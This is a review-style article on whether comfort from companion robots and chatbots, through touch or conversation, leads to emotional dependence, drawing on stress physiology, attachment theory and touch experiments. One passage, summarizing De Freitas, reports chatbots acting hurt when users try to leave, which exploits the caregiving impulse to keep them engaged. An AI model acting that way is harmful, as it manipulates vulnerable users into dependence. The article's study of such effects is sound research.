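# Soothing touch from companion machines and emotional dependence on AI

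## The question and the terms it needs

Companion machines are robots, toys and programs that people keep for company. Some have soft or warm bodies that owners stroke and hold, some carry on a conversation, and a growing number do both. Psychologists and roboticists have studied whether touching a robot calms people, much as the touch of a trusted person can. Other researchers have studied whether people come to depend emotionally on AI systems, mostly chatbots. Few studies examine both questions, so it is unclear whether people who find a robot soothing tend to become emotionally dependent on it.

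In November 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, met robot makers and tried out LOVOT, a family robot made by GROOVE X. According to TV Asahi's *高市総理「ストレスがたまった」家族型ロボに愚痴こぼす* (2026), she told it that she had built up some stress, called it cute and soothing, and asked what would happen if someone kept complaining to it. GROOVE X's chief executive replied that the robots keep listening and are not traumatized. It is harder to say what would happen to the person. Suppose someone comes home after a bad day, hugs a warm robot, feels better, and does the same the next evening. A year later this person cannot bear to be away from it. What would show that the relief caused the dependence, when loneliness alone could explain both the hugging and the clinging?

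Companion machines differ in whether they offer touch, conversation or both. PARO is a furry robot seal that moves and calls when someone strokes it, and care homes use it with people who have dementia. LOVOT rolls on wheels, has a body about as warm as a pet's, and makes sounds but does not talk. AIBO, Sony's robot dog, offers companionship but does no housework, according to ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026). Hugging robots, such as the research machine HuggieBot, have padded bodies and arms that close around a person. Talking plush toys put a microphone, a speaker and a language model inside something soft. Scientists hope that a similar toy, the AI rabbit in Talker News' *Can a robot rabbit toy that uses AI help combat loneliness?* (2026), will help older people with stress and loneliness. Chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI have no body.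 A conversational AI companion is a chatbot with which a person keeps up a personal relationship by text or voice. Comfort robots are ordinary consumer goods in Japan, and The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026) lists Casio's pet-like Moflin and Sharp's interactive Poketomo alongside AIBO. Because LOVOT offers only touch, chatbots only conversation, and talking plush toys both, it is possible in principle to tell the effects of touch and conversation apart.

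### How a companion calms the body

Social buffering occurs when a companion's presence or comfort makes a stress response smaller or shorter. To detect it, researchers put people under stress with a partner and compare them with people who have no support, or only a stranger's, as *Social buffering by siblings in childhood and adolescence* describes. A smaller rise in the stress hormone cortisol, or a quicker return to normal, counts as buffering. The companion can be inanimate. According to *Psychological Stress, Its Reduction, and Long-Term Consequences*, the first publication on buffering of cortisol appears to be a study of infant monkeys that grew up with an artificial mother. They had lower cortisol in a strange cage when the artificial mother was there.

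Affective touch is touch that expresses or produces feeling, such as stroking, hugging or holding hands. Part of its effect starts in the skin, where thin, slow nerve fibres called C-tactile fibres respond best to gentle stroking at skin temperature. They send signals to the insula, a brain region that registers the state of the body. *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction* (Eckstein, Mamaev and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the insula then reduces activity in the amygdala, which triggers fear and stress responses, so that touch works as a signal of safety. The paper extends this proposal to touch from animals and machines "under appropriate conditions". People also find meaning in touch. *Touch as emotion regulation* (Ugurlu and Keltner, 2026) describes experiments in which participants could tell sympathy from anger by a brief touch on the arm, without seeing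 who touched them.

The body has a fast stress system and a slow one. The fast one works through nerves. Within seconds of a threat, the sympathetic nervous system quickens the heart and makes the adrenal glands release adrenaline. The parasympathetic system later slows the heart again. The slow system works through hormones. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, signals to the pituitary gland, which signals to the outer layer of the adrenal glands, which release cortisol into the blood. Cortisol then acts on the brain to stop the signals that triggered its release. Because this process takes time, researchers measure cortisol repeatedly. For example, *Multimodal assessment of sustained threat in adolescents with nonsuicidal self-injury* sampled saliva before a stressful task and again at 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes.

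A hug after a bad day comes late in this sequence, so it may speed recovery but cannot reduce a rise that is already over. An experiment in which people touch a robot before a stressor therefore tests something slightly different from a hug afterward.

The standard way to provoke a stress response in the laboratory is the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015) describes the procedure. A participant has three minutes to prepare, argues for five minutes that he or she is the best candidate for a dream job, and then spends five minutes on mental arithmetic, such as counting down from 2023 in steps of 17. Two or three judges in white coats watch without nodding or smiling while a video camera runs. In about 70–80% of people, cortisol rises two- to threefold compared with people in an unstressed control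 condition. One such control, the Placebo-TSST, keeps the talking and some simple sums but drops the judges and the camera, and almost nobody shows a stress response. The prospect of a bad verdict therefore raises cortisol more than the effort of speaking and calculating does.

To test buffering, experimenters add a companion before or during the interview. When the companion is a robot, the choice of comparison matters a great deal, because a robot may do better than no robot simply because it is new or soft to hold. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) treats comparing robot-present with robot-absent as the bare minimum and recommends adding an inanimate version of the robot and a matched alternative. The test also covers only one kind of distress, fifteen minutes of fear of judgement, which is a poor model of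 grief or of a long evening alone.

The usual bodily measures do not capture comfort directly, and none of them measures dependence. Cortisol shows how active the slower stress system is. It also peaks after waking and falls through the day, so *Fast and slow gene expression changes in blood following acute social stress* started every session between 11:00 and noon. Cortisol often doesn't match what people feel. In one of the Trier experiments that Frisch and colleagues review, self-reported stress was unrelated to cortisol. Results outside the laboratory are also mixed. *Physiological reactions to acute stressors and subjective stress during daily life*, a review of 104 studies, found a direct positive link in more than a third of those that compared cortisol with stressors or felt stress at the same moment.

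Heart rate reacts within seconds, so it can capture the response to a short hug. But it also goes up when people stand, talk or laugh, and down when they sit still, as they tend to do with a robot on their lap. It can also differ from cortisol. In the Trier experiment of *Smelling the romantic partner's natural body odor*, a partner's scent raised felt stress and the fast nervous-system response but not cortisol.

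Oxytocin is the easiest of the three to overinterpret. The hormone plays a part in birth, breastfeeding and bonding, so a rise after stroking a robot can look like proof of a bond. Tabak, Leng and colleagues (2022) urge caution in *Advances in human oxytocin measurement*, because researchers have linked higher blood levels both to fathers' play with their babies and to social stress among strangers. Resting levels in the blood also do not track levels in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. A single sample is weak evidence even about the person who gave it, according to *Salivary and plasmatic oxytocin are not reliable trait markers*. A rise shows that the body reacted to something, but identifying the cause requires a good comparison condition.

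### Emotional dependence and what resembles it

Emotional dependence means needing a particular source of comfort so much that its absence causes distress or that relying on it crowds out other ways of coping. A LOVOT owner would be dependent if they could no longer settle after an argument without the robot, had stopped phoning the friend who used to help, and lay awake while it was away for repair. Psychologists have long measured something similar between people. The questionnaire in *The Impact of Insecure Attachment on Emotional Dependence on a Partner* has 23 items, on topics such as fear of abandonment and dropping one's plans whenever the partner turns up. A similar measure for AI in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes sadness and anxiety at the thought of losing the connection with the AI.

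*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and overreliance as reliance that is compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy. The paper doesn't specify how much comfort is too much. It treats harm as a separate question, because a person can rely heavily on an AI without being harmed.

Liking a machine is much weaker than depending on it. A visitor who enjoys stroking PARO at a trade fair and never thinks of it again likes the robot. People can also use a machine often without depending on it. An owner may pat AIBO every morning and hardly notice a week without it. Confiding in a machine does not amount to dependence either. Under the coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, even disclosing trauma counts as attachment only if the user also depends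 emotionally on the AI's responses or speaks of a relationship.

In psychology, attachment is a lasting tie to a particular figure whom someone seeks for comfort under threat and uses as a base for exploring. A woman is attached to someone if she wants that person beside her when she is ill and travels more boldly because that person is a phone call away. She may also cope perfectly well alone. Khan and Blagrove insist that hours of use cannot stand in for evidence of this kind.

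They also require selectivity, meaning a preference for one particular partner over an equally good alternative of the same kind. Robots allow an unusually well-controlled test of this, because an experimenter can set an owner's robot beside an identical unit and even copy the memory across. After Sony withdrew support for AIBO in 2014, owners paid third parties to keep their own robots running, which resembles such a test except that nobody controlled what else they could have chosen. Separation distress, which is distress when a particular partner becomes unavailable, is harder to identify with a robot, because an owner whose robot stops responding may simply be annoyed that an appliance has broken.

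Addiction is the strongest claim. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue that calling something an addiction requires convincing evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and functional impairment, and that research on chatbots had not provided it. A person would meet this description if they repeatedly tried and failed to stop chatting through the night, were distressed by it and lost their job because of it.

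Many questionnaires do not make these distinctions. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* One study combined difficulty in stopping, agreement with the statement "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and a preference for ChatGPT when looking things up into a single score. A high total could therefore reflect loss of control, affection or convenience. People's descriptions of themselves do not settle who is dependent either. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* and found that those who called themselves dependent on chatbots did not score as dependent on existing scales.

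### Three links between touch and dependence

The worry that soothing robots make people dependent bundles together three claims:

1. The machine's touch relieves stress.
2. People who get more relief from it later become more dependent on it.
3. Touch adds dependence beyond what conversation already produces.

Researchers can gather evidence that touch relieves stress in a single afternoon in a laboratory. They randomly assign people to touch a robot or not, expose everyone to the same stressor, and compare the groups' averages. This comparison can't show whether people who feel more relief also become more dependent, because that depends on differences between individuals. A robot might calm everyone equally, and a few people might become dependent for unrelated reasons.

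To say that relief predicts dependence, researchers have to measure relief first and dependence later, in the same people. If they measure both on one day, a correlation could equally mean that people who already depend on a robot find it more soothing. For the same reason they need to know how dependent each person was at the start. In its simplest form the analysis estimates

later dependence = a + b × early relief + c × early dependence + error

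where a, b and c are numbers that the researchers fit to the data. Relief predicts dependence if b is reliably above zero, that is, if people who got more relief ended up more dependent than others who had started at the same level.

One person's relief is the difference between their stress response without the robot and with it. This is hard to measure because it requires two stress tests, and the cortisol response tends to shrink when people repeat the test. Varying the order corrects for this in the group average, but not for any one participant. If researchers instead use questionnaires and count "it comforts me when I am upset" as relief in the spring and as dependence in the autumn, the two scores will correlate regardless of the robot's effect.

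Early relief from a robot could predict later dependence without causing it, because lonely people may both get more relief and be more likely to become dependent. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) distinguishes causal effects from associations. The study randomly varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user, so it could report the effects of that variation. It also found that people with more separation distress had a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, but described this only as an association.

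To test whether touch causes dependence, researchers must assign touch at random, let people live with the machine for weeks or months, and then measure dependence. To test whether touch adds to the effect of conversation, they must give both groups the same talking machine but let only one group hold it. Greater dependence among the holders could then be attributed to touch. It would not show that relief was the reason, since people may also see a machine they can hold as more alive, or spend more time with it.

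## Theories of how comfort could lead to dependence

Someone who hugs a robot after every bad day could come to depend on it for several reasons. The robot may become the figure they turn to when they are frightened, their body may adjust to having it close by, or they may learn that a hug ends the bad feeling. Psychologists and neuroscientists have theories about each process, based mostly on studies of infants, couples and laboratory animals. The theories differ on who would become dependent on a soothing machine and what would happen if it broke down.

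### Seeking comfort under threat

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby adopted the word "attachment" in the 1950s to replace "dependency", which had theoretical associations he did not want. He pictured attachment as a control system, somewhat like a thermostat. A child keeps track of whether a protective figure is within reach. Danger, tiredness, illness, pain, hunger, strange surroundings and the figure's absence all lower the child's sense of security. When security falls below a set level, the child cries, searches or clings. Contact restores security and the behaviour stops. According to *Children with disrupted attachment histories*, finding an alternative attachment figure can also stop it, so in principle a machine could too.

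The psychologist Mary Ainsworth gave researchers a way to observe attachment. In her Strange Situation, a one-year-old plays in an unfamiliar room while the mother leaves and returns. Ainsworth (1979) described a large group of babies who used the mother as a secure base, exploring while she was there. Ten years later, in *Attachments Beyond Infancy*, Ainsworth extended attachment theory to ties throughout life. As Khan and Blagrove summarize her criteria, an affectional bond lasts, concerns a particular figure whom no one else can replace, matters emotionally, makes the person want to stay close, and causes distress when something forces the two apart. The bond counts as an attachment only if the figure is also a secure base and a safe haven, meaning a source of comfort under threat.

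According to this theory, a soothing machine becomes an attachment figure only if people seek it out when they feel threatened. For example, a LOVOT owner might reach for the robot after a worrying phone call from the hospital. If a robot calms a volunteer who strokes it because an experimenter said to, it hasn't met this condition, since the volunteer didn't seek it out.

### Adjusting to a partner's presence

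Social baseline theory holds that because humans evolved in groups, the brain treats having other people nearby as normal. The psychologists Lane Beckes and James Coan, who set out the theory in *Social Baseline Theory*, argued that being with others saves effort. *The economy of social resources and its influence on spatial perceptions* illustrates this with ostriches. An ostrich that feeds alone has to look for food and watch for predators at the same time. In a group, each bird has less food available, but the birds share the watching, and the extra time for eating more than makes up for the competition.

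*Loneliness, Social Integration and Consumption of Sugar-Containing Beverages* describes two ways that people save effort by being with others. In risk distribution, each person can be less vigilant because a group has more eyes and ears, as it does among ostriches. Load sharing requires a close relationship, in which people save effort because they trust and rely on each other.

*Cognitive Processes Unfold in a Social Context* treats having company as people's baseline. In a social buffering experiment, this makes the person with a partner the neutral case, while the person facing the stressor alone is below baseline and working harder to make up the difference. A partner's absence can therefore be a strain even if their presence never felt special. Coan and David Sbarra added in *Social Baseline Theory* (2015) that the brain partly includes close partners in its representation of the self,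 so someone who loses a partner has to redefine themselves as independent.

Company may calm people because they expect others to share the work of dealing with problems. For this to apply to a robot, the brain would have to treat the robot as company. A robot partly qualifies, since the review *Social baseline theory* describes regulation as easier near "familiar and predictable others", and a robot is both after a few months. But a companion robot such as LOVOT cannot call a doctor or help with the rent. If the expectation of shared work is what calms people, a robot's effect ought to fade as its owner learns that it cannot help in these ways.

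The American psychiatrist Myron Hofer came to a related idea from experiments on rats. *Relationships as Regulators* (Hofer, 1984) describes how two-week-old pups react to losing their mother in two stages. They first protest with ultrasonic cries. Over the following hours and days, their heart rate and body temperature fall and their sleep becomes disturbed. Hofer's group could prevent the cries with a familiar littermate, an object that smelled and felt like one, or the mother herself under anaesthetic, but to their surprise, the slower changes still occurred.

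The researchers then found that restoring a single part of the mother's care could prevent one slow change without affecting the others. Her warmth kept the pups active, her milk kept their heart rate up, and touch on their backs kept their growth hormone levels up. Hofer called these influences regulators hidden within the relationship. Separation removes them all at once, so the resulting changes look like a single reaction.

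Hofer suggested, with many cautions about generalizing from rats, that something similar might happen in human bereavement. Bereaved people have waves of distress that last minutes, and a background disturbance of sleep, appetite and concentration that lasts weeks or months. The background disturbance might come partly from the loss of everyday contact. To test this, he proposed comparing bereaved people who had lived with the person who died to those who had lived hundreds of miles away and heard the news by telephone. If he was right, both groups might have equally strong waves of distress, but the distant group would have less background disturbance. He knew of no study that had done this. He also thought that memories and expectations of a partner could regulate an adult's body, so humans would be less reliant on contact than rat pups.

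Hofer had also heard that people who sail alone on long voyages come to treat the boat as a person and become attuned to its every movement, as if the motion had replaced social contact. This secondhand account is the closest his paper comes to discussing a companion machine.

The rat experiments suggest that relief from distress does not always indicate dependence. A soft object stopped the pups' cries without providing what their bodies relied on, and a robot might do the same for a crying person. Conversely, someone who sleeps beside a warm robot every night might come to need it for sleep without ever finding it especially comforting.

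### Learning from relief

In relief learning, a person who feels bad, hugs a robot and feels better becomes more likely to hug it again the next time they feel bad. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, because removing something unpleasant strengthens the act that came before it. This can happen even if the person has no emotional bond with the robot.

A simple learning rule shows what follows. After each hug, the person adjusts how much relief they expect from the next one:

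new expectation = old expectation + α × (relief − old expectation)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the person learns. Suppose every hug lowers distress by 5 points, α is 0.2 and the person begins by expecting no relief. They expect 1 point of relief after the first hug, 1.8 after the second and about 4.5 after the tenth, and the expectation levels off near 5. For someone who gets only 2 points of relief from each hug, it levels off near 2. If people choose whichever source of comfort they expect to help most, those who get more relief from the robot will turn to it more often. This is the most direct reason to think that early relief predicts later dependence.

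Relying on a robot for comfort could also weaken other ways of coping. If a robot's hug soothes its owner in a minute and phoning a friend takes half an hour, the owner may phone less, and the friendship may become less of a comfort. But the rule that people repeat whatever relieves distress also applies to a hot bath. It does not predict that owners would prefer their robot to an identical one or grieve when it is gone, only that they would look for the next best source of comfort.

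Touch can act as a reward in this kind of learning. According to *Touch-induced face conditioning is mediated by genetic variation*, soft touch is pleasant enough to make animals, and possibly people, like a neutral setting where they receive it. The study linked this learning to variation in an opioid receptor gene and found no such link for the oxytocin receptor.

A more specific theory involves the opioids that the body makes, which act on the same receptors as morphine. *Opioid Regulation of Social Homeostasis* (Løseth, Eikemo and Leknes, 2024) reviews this theory, in which friendly contact releases these opioids and feels good partly because of them. Isolation lowers opioid activity and feels somewhat like drug withdrawal. An opioid drug can relieve this distress directly, so a lonely person may take the drug instead of looking for company.

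In *State-dependent μ-opioid modulation of social motivation*, Loseth, Ellingsen and Leknes (2014) distinguish contact that animals seek for relief from contact they seek for pleasure. Opioid drugs tend to make comfortable animals more sociable. When animals are distressed by isolation, the same drugs make them seek contact less, apparently because the drugs have already relieved the distress. Loseth and colleagues therefore regard drug use during distress as dangerous. They add that the drug does not meet the need for connection and may deepen loneliness by keeping people from seeking connection.

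None of these papers is about robots, but their reasoning is easy to extend. If stroking a robot released opioids in a distressed person, the robot might remove the urge to seek human company in the same way. Clinging to the robot when upset would then carry more risk than playing with it when in a good mood, and the owners who got the most relief would seek other people least.

There is much less evidence in humans than in animals. Løseth and colleagues state that nobody has yet tested whether the soothing effect of social support in humans depends on these receptors. Opioids dampen part of the human stress response. University of Vienna's *New paper on stress responses published in Neuropsychopharmacology* describes a trial in which 80 women received 10 mg of morphine or a placebo before a stressful task. Morphine prevented the usual rise in cortisol. But in four earlier studies that Løseth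 and colleagues cite, opioid drugs did not make people feel better during stress.

Experiments on the pleasure of touch are even harder to reconcile with the opioid account. *The role of social isolation in opioid addiction* describes one in which neither morphine nor an opioid blocker changed how pleasant people found brush strokes on the arm, though they could not see who was holding the brush. In *Touch Perception Altered by Chronic Pain and by Opioid Blockade*, a blocker made touch about 10% more pleasant for healthy people. This result contradicts the simple idea that touch is pleasant because it releases opioids, but it is compatible with the idea that people value touch more when their opioid activity is low. The opioid blocker in *Naltrexone alters responses to social and physical warmth* affected responses to a warm object as well as to loved ones, which hints that a machine's warmth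 might matter. The opioid account is a reasonable hypothesis about robots, but it has not yet been tested directly.

### Comfort that makes people more independent

The psychologist Brooke Feeney made the opposite prediction in *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007). She argued that people become more self-sufficient when a partner accepts their need for support and responds sensitively to their distress, and her studies of couples supported this. The idea follows from the concept of a secure base, in which someone who is sure of finding help can stop worrying about it and get on with other things, while someone whose partner dismisses their distress has more reason to cling.

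By this reasoning, a robot that never fails to comfort its owner should make the owner more independent. The owner would hug it, calm down and go out. Dependence would be more of a concern with an unreliable robot, such as one whose battery often dies or whose software changes its behaviour.

It is uncertain whether Feeney's hypothesis applies to companion robots. It concerns accepting someone's dependence when they need support, and a robot that responds the same way to every touch cannot tell a crisis from a habit, as a good partner can. The supported partners in her studies also knew that a person had chosen to help them, which may explain their confidence.

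The paradox can also be reconciled with Hofer's regulators, because Feeney measured how people function while they have a supportive partner, whereas Hofer was concerned with what happens when the partner is gone. A LOVOT owner could become bolder at work and still sleep badly for weeks after the robot breaks. Researchers who measured only one of these effects would call her independent or dependent according to which one they chose.

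### Four questions for classifying a tie

With so many processes in play, the word "bond" can mean almost anything. Khan and Blagrove propose four questions that researchers should ask about a particular person and a particular robot:

1. **Is there a tie?** The relationship must outlast the novelty of the robot, which takes at least a few weeks. The person must seek contact by choice, show distress at a real interruption and report that the relationship matters to them.
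2. **Is it selective?** Researchers must observe the preference in behaviour, for example in how long the person spends with this robot and with a matching one that they have no history with.
3. **What does the robot regulate?** Researchers measure each bodily effect separately, such as a smaller stress response, less pain or steadier sleep, and compare it with a suitable control.
4. **Do people seek it for security?** Researchers introduce a threat or a demanding task, vary whether the robot is available, and observe whether the person turns to it or explores more when it is there.

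A tie counts as an attachment if the answers on the tie, selectivity and security are all positive, and as an "affective social bond" if the answers on the tie, selectivity and regulation are all positive. Weaker results have other names. For instance, a robot that lowers the stress of anyone who strokes it provides "non-specific regulation", which is not a relationship. Khan and Blagrove also want researchers to separate "not met" from "not tested", because a study that never offered an alternative robot has not shown that its participants lacked a preference.

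One proposed test of selectivity is to offer an owner up to four versions of their robot: the original with its memory, the original with its memory erased, a new unit with the memory copied across, and a new unit with no memory. An owner who is just as happy with the copied memory in a new unit is attached to a character that a company can reproduce. A proposed test for a secure base is to give participants an unsolvable puzzle. They work on it with their own robot absent, present but silent, or present and encouraging, and also with an unfamiliar robot of the same model. If the robot is a secure base, people should persist longer when it is present, even if silent, than when it is absent, and the unfamiliar robot should not have this effect.

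Regulating a person's stress response is easy to confuse with acting as a safe haven. If a frightened man's heart rate falls because his robot happens to be on his lap, the robot has regulated his stress response, but it has acted as a safe haven only if he reached for it.

Khan and Blagrove include regulation because selectivity is easy to fake. A robot that remembers its owner's name and history will seem like a unique partner, and owners will describe it as one. Khan and Blagrove think a bodily change that depends on the specific robot is much harder to fake. Their rules are not quite this strict, however. In their model report, a robot passes the regulation question after being compared only with its absence, not with a matched robot, and the tie still counts as an affective social bond. An owner who preferred her own LOVOT but would be calmed by any LOVOT could receive the same verdict.

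The procedure does not measure emotional dependence as such, because it does not test whether the robot has displaced friends or other ways of coping. It would also find no tie in someone who could not sleep without a robot but did not care which robot it was. The procedure is more useful for finding out what a person would lose. It also raises an ethical problem, because testing for a tie requires a real separation that causes distress, and separation hurts most for people who have formed a tie. Khan and Blagrove advise against planned separations for children and care-home residents.

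### Regulation under stress and continuous regulation

Khan and Blagrove divide the robot's possible effects on the body by timing. Phasic regulation happens in response to an event. Examples are a smaller stress response during a mock job interview and less pain during an injection. Tonic regulation is continuous, as when a partner's warmth and routines help set someone's body temperature and hours of sleep. The body then adjusts to the partner's presence, much as social baseline theory suggests, and has to do extra work when the partner is gone.

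They consider tonic dependence harder to detect. A man who relies on his robot only under stress will notice his dependence the next time he faces a crisis without it. If his resting heart rate and sleep have come to depend on the robot, he will see no sign of it on an ordinary day, and he can truthfully report that he enjoys having the robot around. Usage logs and mood questionnaires will not reveal the dependence either, because he can be dependent without using the robot more or feeling worse. To detect it, researchers would have to measure his heart rate and sleep before he gets the robot and again after it is gone.

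Most laboratory studies of soothing robots last about an hour and include a stressor, so they can detect only short-lived (phasic) effects. They provide little evidence about the dependence that most worries Khan and Blagrove, which may also be rare so far. Khan and Blagrove think that no current robot regulates a person's temperature or heart through contact well enough for a study, although LOVOT's warm body seems at least a step in that direction.

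Khan and Blagrove also predict that a chatbot, an animated character on a screen and a robot that nobody can touch will all regulate the same things. A robot that responds to touch should differ from them only in the effects that require contact. If they are right, touch would change what a person comes to rely on but would not necessarily strengthen the person's tie to the machine.

### Strong attachment without touch

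De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, applies attachment theory to chatbots and argues that people's relationships with AI companions already show four marks of attachment. Users keep the companion close through daily use, show distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and to some extent use it as a secure base for the rest of their lives. He calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine qualities that people rarely find together in one friend. A companion replies, seems to understand, validates feelings, does not appear to judge, and is available at any hour.

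He adds a second mechanism, the caregiving system, which people have alongside the attachment system. It motivates them to protect someone who seems distressed, and a chatbot that acts hurt when its user wants to log off activates it. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. Adolescents may be especially susceptible, as may older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to care for.

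Two testable predictions follow. If researchers strengthen people's attachment to a chatbot, for example through repeated conversations, its displays of distress should do more to keep them talking. And users who feel responsible for the AI should be more likely to withdraw from other people than equally attached users who don't.

De Freitas's claim that these relationships are attachments is open to dispute. His four criteria for attachment do not include selectivity, which Ainsworth required. He also concedes that, of the four, a secure base has the most tentative evidence, and on Ainsworth's definition a bond without a secure base is not an attachment. Khan and Blagrove agree with earlier reviewers that no human–robot relationship has yet met the full definition. They and De Freitas differ partly on standards of evidence, since he accepts users' reports of closeness and comfort, while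 they want experiments that vary whether the agent is available.

A table in his paper compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and humans on seven features that should intensify attachment and caregiving: whether the target is reciprocal, empathetic, available, sentient, validating and non-judgmental, and whether it elicits caregiving. Touch is not among them, so the account predicts strong attachment even to a companion that nobody can hold. It also suggests that LOVOT, which has trouble validating feelings because it cannot talk, should produce weaker attachment than a good chatbot, unless its appeals for care make up the difference.

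The table does not rule out an effect of touch. Touch might add to attachment directly, or make a machine seem more sentient or more in need of care. But if De Freitas is right that the listed features are enough on their own, strong attachment among owners of talking plush toys would not show that softness contributed to it.

### What would count against each theory

| Theory | Observation that would count against it for soothing machines |
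|---|---|
| Attachment theory | Owners who never seek the robot when frightened are as distressed to lose it as owners who do |
| Social baseline theory | A familiar robot reliably calms its owner, but the owner needs no extra effort to cope when it is away |
| Hidden regulators | Removing a robot that gave warmth and touch every night leaves sleep and heart rate unchanged |
| Relief learning | People who get more relief at first do not turn to the robot more often later |
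| Opioid account | Touch calms distressed people just as well when a drug blocks their opioid receptors |
| Dependency paradox | Owners of a reliably comforting robot become less self-sufficient than owners of an unreliable one |
| De Freitas's account | Chatbots with the seven listed features produce no more attachment than chatbots without them |

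## Laboratory experiments on touch between people

In a typical experiment, one person touches another shortly before or during something stressful, and researchers compare the stress response with that of people who weren't touched. These experiments show fairly clearly that touch can calm people, but less clearly whether it matters who does the touching. That question is relevant to machines because if only a loved one's touch worked, a robot would have to become something like a loved one before its touch could soothe anyone.

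### Holding hands under threat

In 2006 James Coan, who later set out social baseline theory with Lane Beckes, published a brain-imaging experiment with two colleagues. Sixteen married women were warned on some trials that they might get an electric shock. Each woman did this while holding her husband's hand, while holding a male stranger's hand, and while holding no hand. Brain regions involved in responding to threat were less active when the women held a hand, and the husband's hand had a broader effect than the stranger's. The women who were happiest with their marriages showed the weakest threat response while holding their husbands' hands.

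In 2017 Coan and other colleagues published a larger version of the experiment with 110 people, each paired with a spouse, an unmarried partner or a friend. As before, holding that person's hand weakened the brain's response to threat.

Unlike in most of the experiments that followed, each person went through every condition, so researchers can calculate how much a particular person benefited from a particular hand. They need a measure like this to test whether relief predicts dependence. The link with marital happiness also suggests that the people who get the most relief are not necessarily the neediest. But a correlation among 16 women is weak evidence. It could arise because a good marriage makes a husband's hand more calming, or because calmer women have happier marriages. Brain activity during a few seconds of threat is also very different from what someone feels after a bad day.

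### A massage, a conversation or an embrace

In *Effects of different kinds of couple interaction on cortisol and heart rate*, Ditzen, Neumann and colleagues (2007) compared touch with verbal support. They recruited 67 women aged 20 to 37 who had been living with a male partner for at least a year, and randomly assigned them to one of three ten-minute conditions before the Trier Social Stress Test. Twenty women had a neck and shoulder massage from their partner, 22 received verbal support from him, and 25 had no interaction with him.

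The women who had the massage showed smaller cortisol and heart rate responses to the test than the other two groups. Verbal support alone did not change the stress response. This is about as close as research on couples comes to comparing a touch-only robot with a talk-only chatbot.

Talking may still help, despite this result. *Romantic partner embraces reduce cortisol release after acute stress induction in women* (Berretz, Cebula and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Heinrichs and colleagues in which men released less cortisol during the Trier test if they had prepared for it with social support. Ditzen and colleagues note that women in earlier studies had also responded little to verbal support from a husband. A partner's advice just before a speech may sound like one more judgement. Because no woman in Ditzen and colleagues' experiment had a massage from a stranger,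 it cannot separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the massage.

The women's blood levels of oxytocin did not differ between the groups. This does not fit well with Ugurlu and Keltner's proposal that touch regulates emotion partly by releasing oxytocin, although blood levels are a poor indicator of levels in the brain.

Two other experiments that Berretz and colleagues summarize combined several kinds of affection. Grewen and colleagues had couples hold hands for ten minutes and then hug for 20 seconds before speaking in public. These couples' blood pressure and heart rate rose less than those of couples who did not touch. Pauley and colleagues had romantic partners or friends talk for ten minutes about fond memories and then embrace for less than ten seconds. These pairs' hearts and blood vessels reacted less to stress than those of people who only sat together or waited apart.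 However, cortisol rose more in friends who had expressed affection than in romantic partners who had only sat together. Affection from the wrong person, or in an awkward setting, may be slightly stressful in itself.

Berretz and colleagues studied the effect of a short embrace without a massage or conversation. They tested 76 people (40 women and 36 men, average age 22) who came to the laboratory as couples. Some couples embraced for 20 seconds while the experimenter waited outside, and the others did not embrace. Each couple then took the Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor Test together. Both partners put a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while looking into a camera, and an aloof stranger in a lab coat corrected them if they looked away or talked. Because everyone had their partner in the room, the comparison separates the effect of the embrace from the effect of company.

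Embracing a partner lowered women's cortisol but not men's. Twenty-five minutes after the ice water, the average logarithm of cortisol in saliva was 1.34 in women who had embraced their partner and 1.89 in women who had not. If these are natural logarithms, as the size of the values suggests, a typical woman in the embrace group had about 40% less cortisol. Men averaged 2.28 after an embrace and 2.06 without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

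The embrace had no detectable effect on blood pressure or mood in either sex. It also didn't change how painful, stressful or unpleasant people found the ice water. The researchers suspect that pain activates the fast stress system so strongly that a hug has little effect on it, which would explain why their blood pressure results differ from those of Grewen and Pauley.

The lack of an effect on mood matters for the theory that people learn from relief, because it is hard to see how someone would learn to seek another hug if the first lowered their cortisol without changing how they felt. Studies that measure only cortisol could therefore overestimate how strongly touch teaches people to seek more of it. However, a mood questionnaire given every ten or fifteen minutes could miss a brief moment of comfort.

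The finding in women is suggestive at best. Each group had about 20 women, and the groups differed reliably at only one measurement after the ice water. The difference at 15 minutes was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

### A hand on one's own heart

Dreisörner, Junker and colleagues (2021), in *Self-soothing touch and being hugged reduce cortisol responses to stress*, included self-touch as a comparison, which most research on robots does not. They put 159 healthy people aged 18 to 35 through the Trier Social Stress Test. Some received a 20-second hug, some used a soothing gesture on themselves, such as placing a hand on the heart, and a control group made paper planes. Both the hug and the self-touch reduced the cortisol response.

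The hugs came from strangers, which the researchers thought might explain why the hugs reduced stress less than in earlier studies (PsyPost, 2021). Participants rated self-touch as more pleasant than the hug, though they generally preferred the hug to making paper planes.

Social buffering requires a companion. Self-touch involves no companion and creates no bond, so a smaller stress response after it is not social buffering. Cortisol measurements alone cannot distinguish the two effects. If people who hug a robot have lower cortisol than people who sit alone, the robot may have acted as a companion, or the hug may have worked in the same way as a hand on the chest. To tell these apart, researchers would need a third group who use self-touch or hold a cushion.

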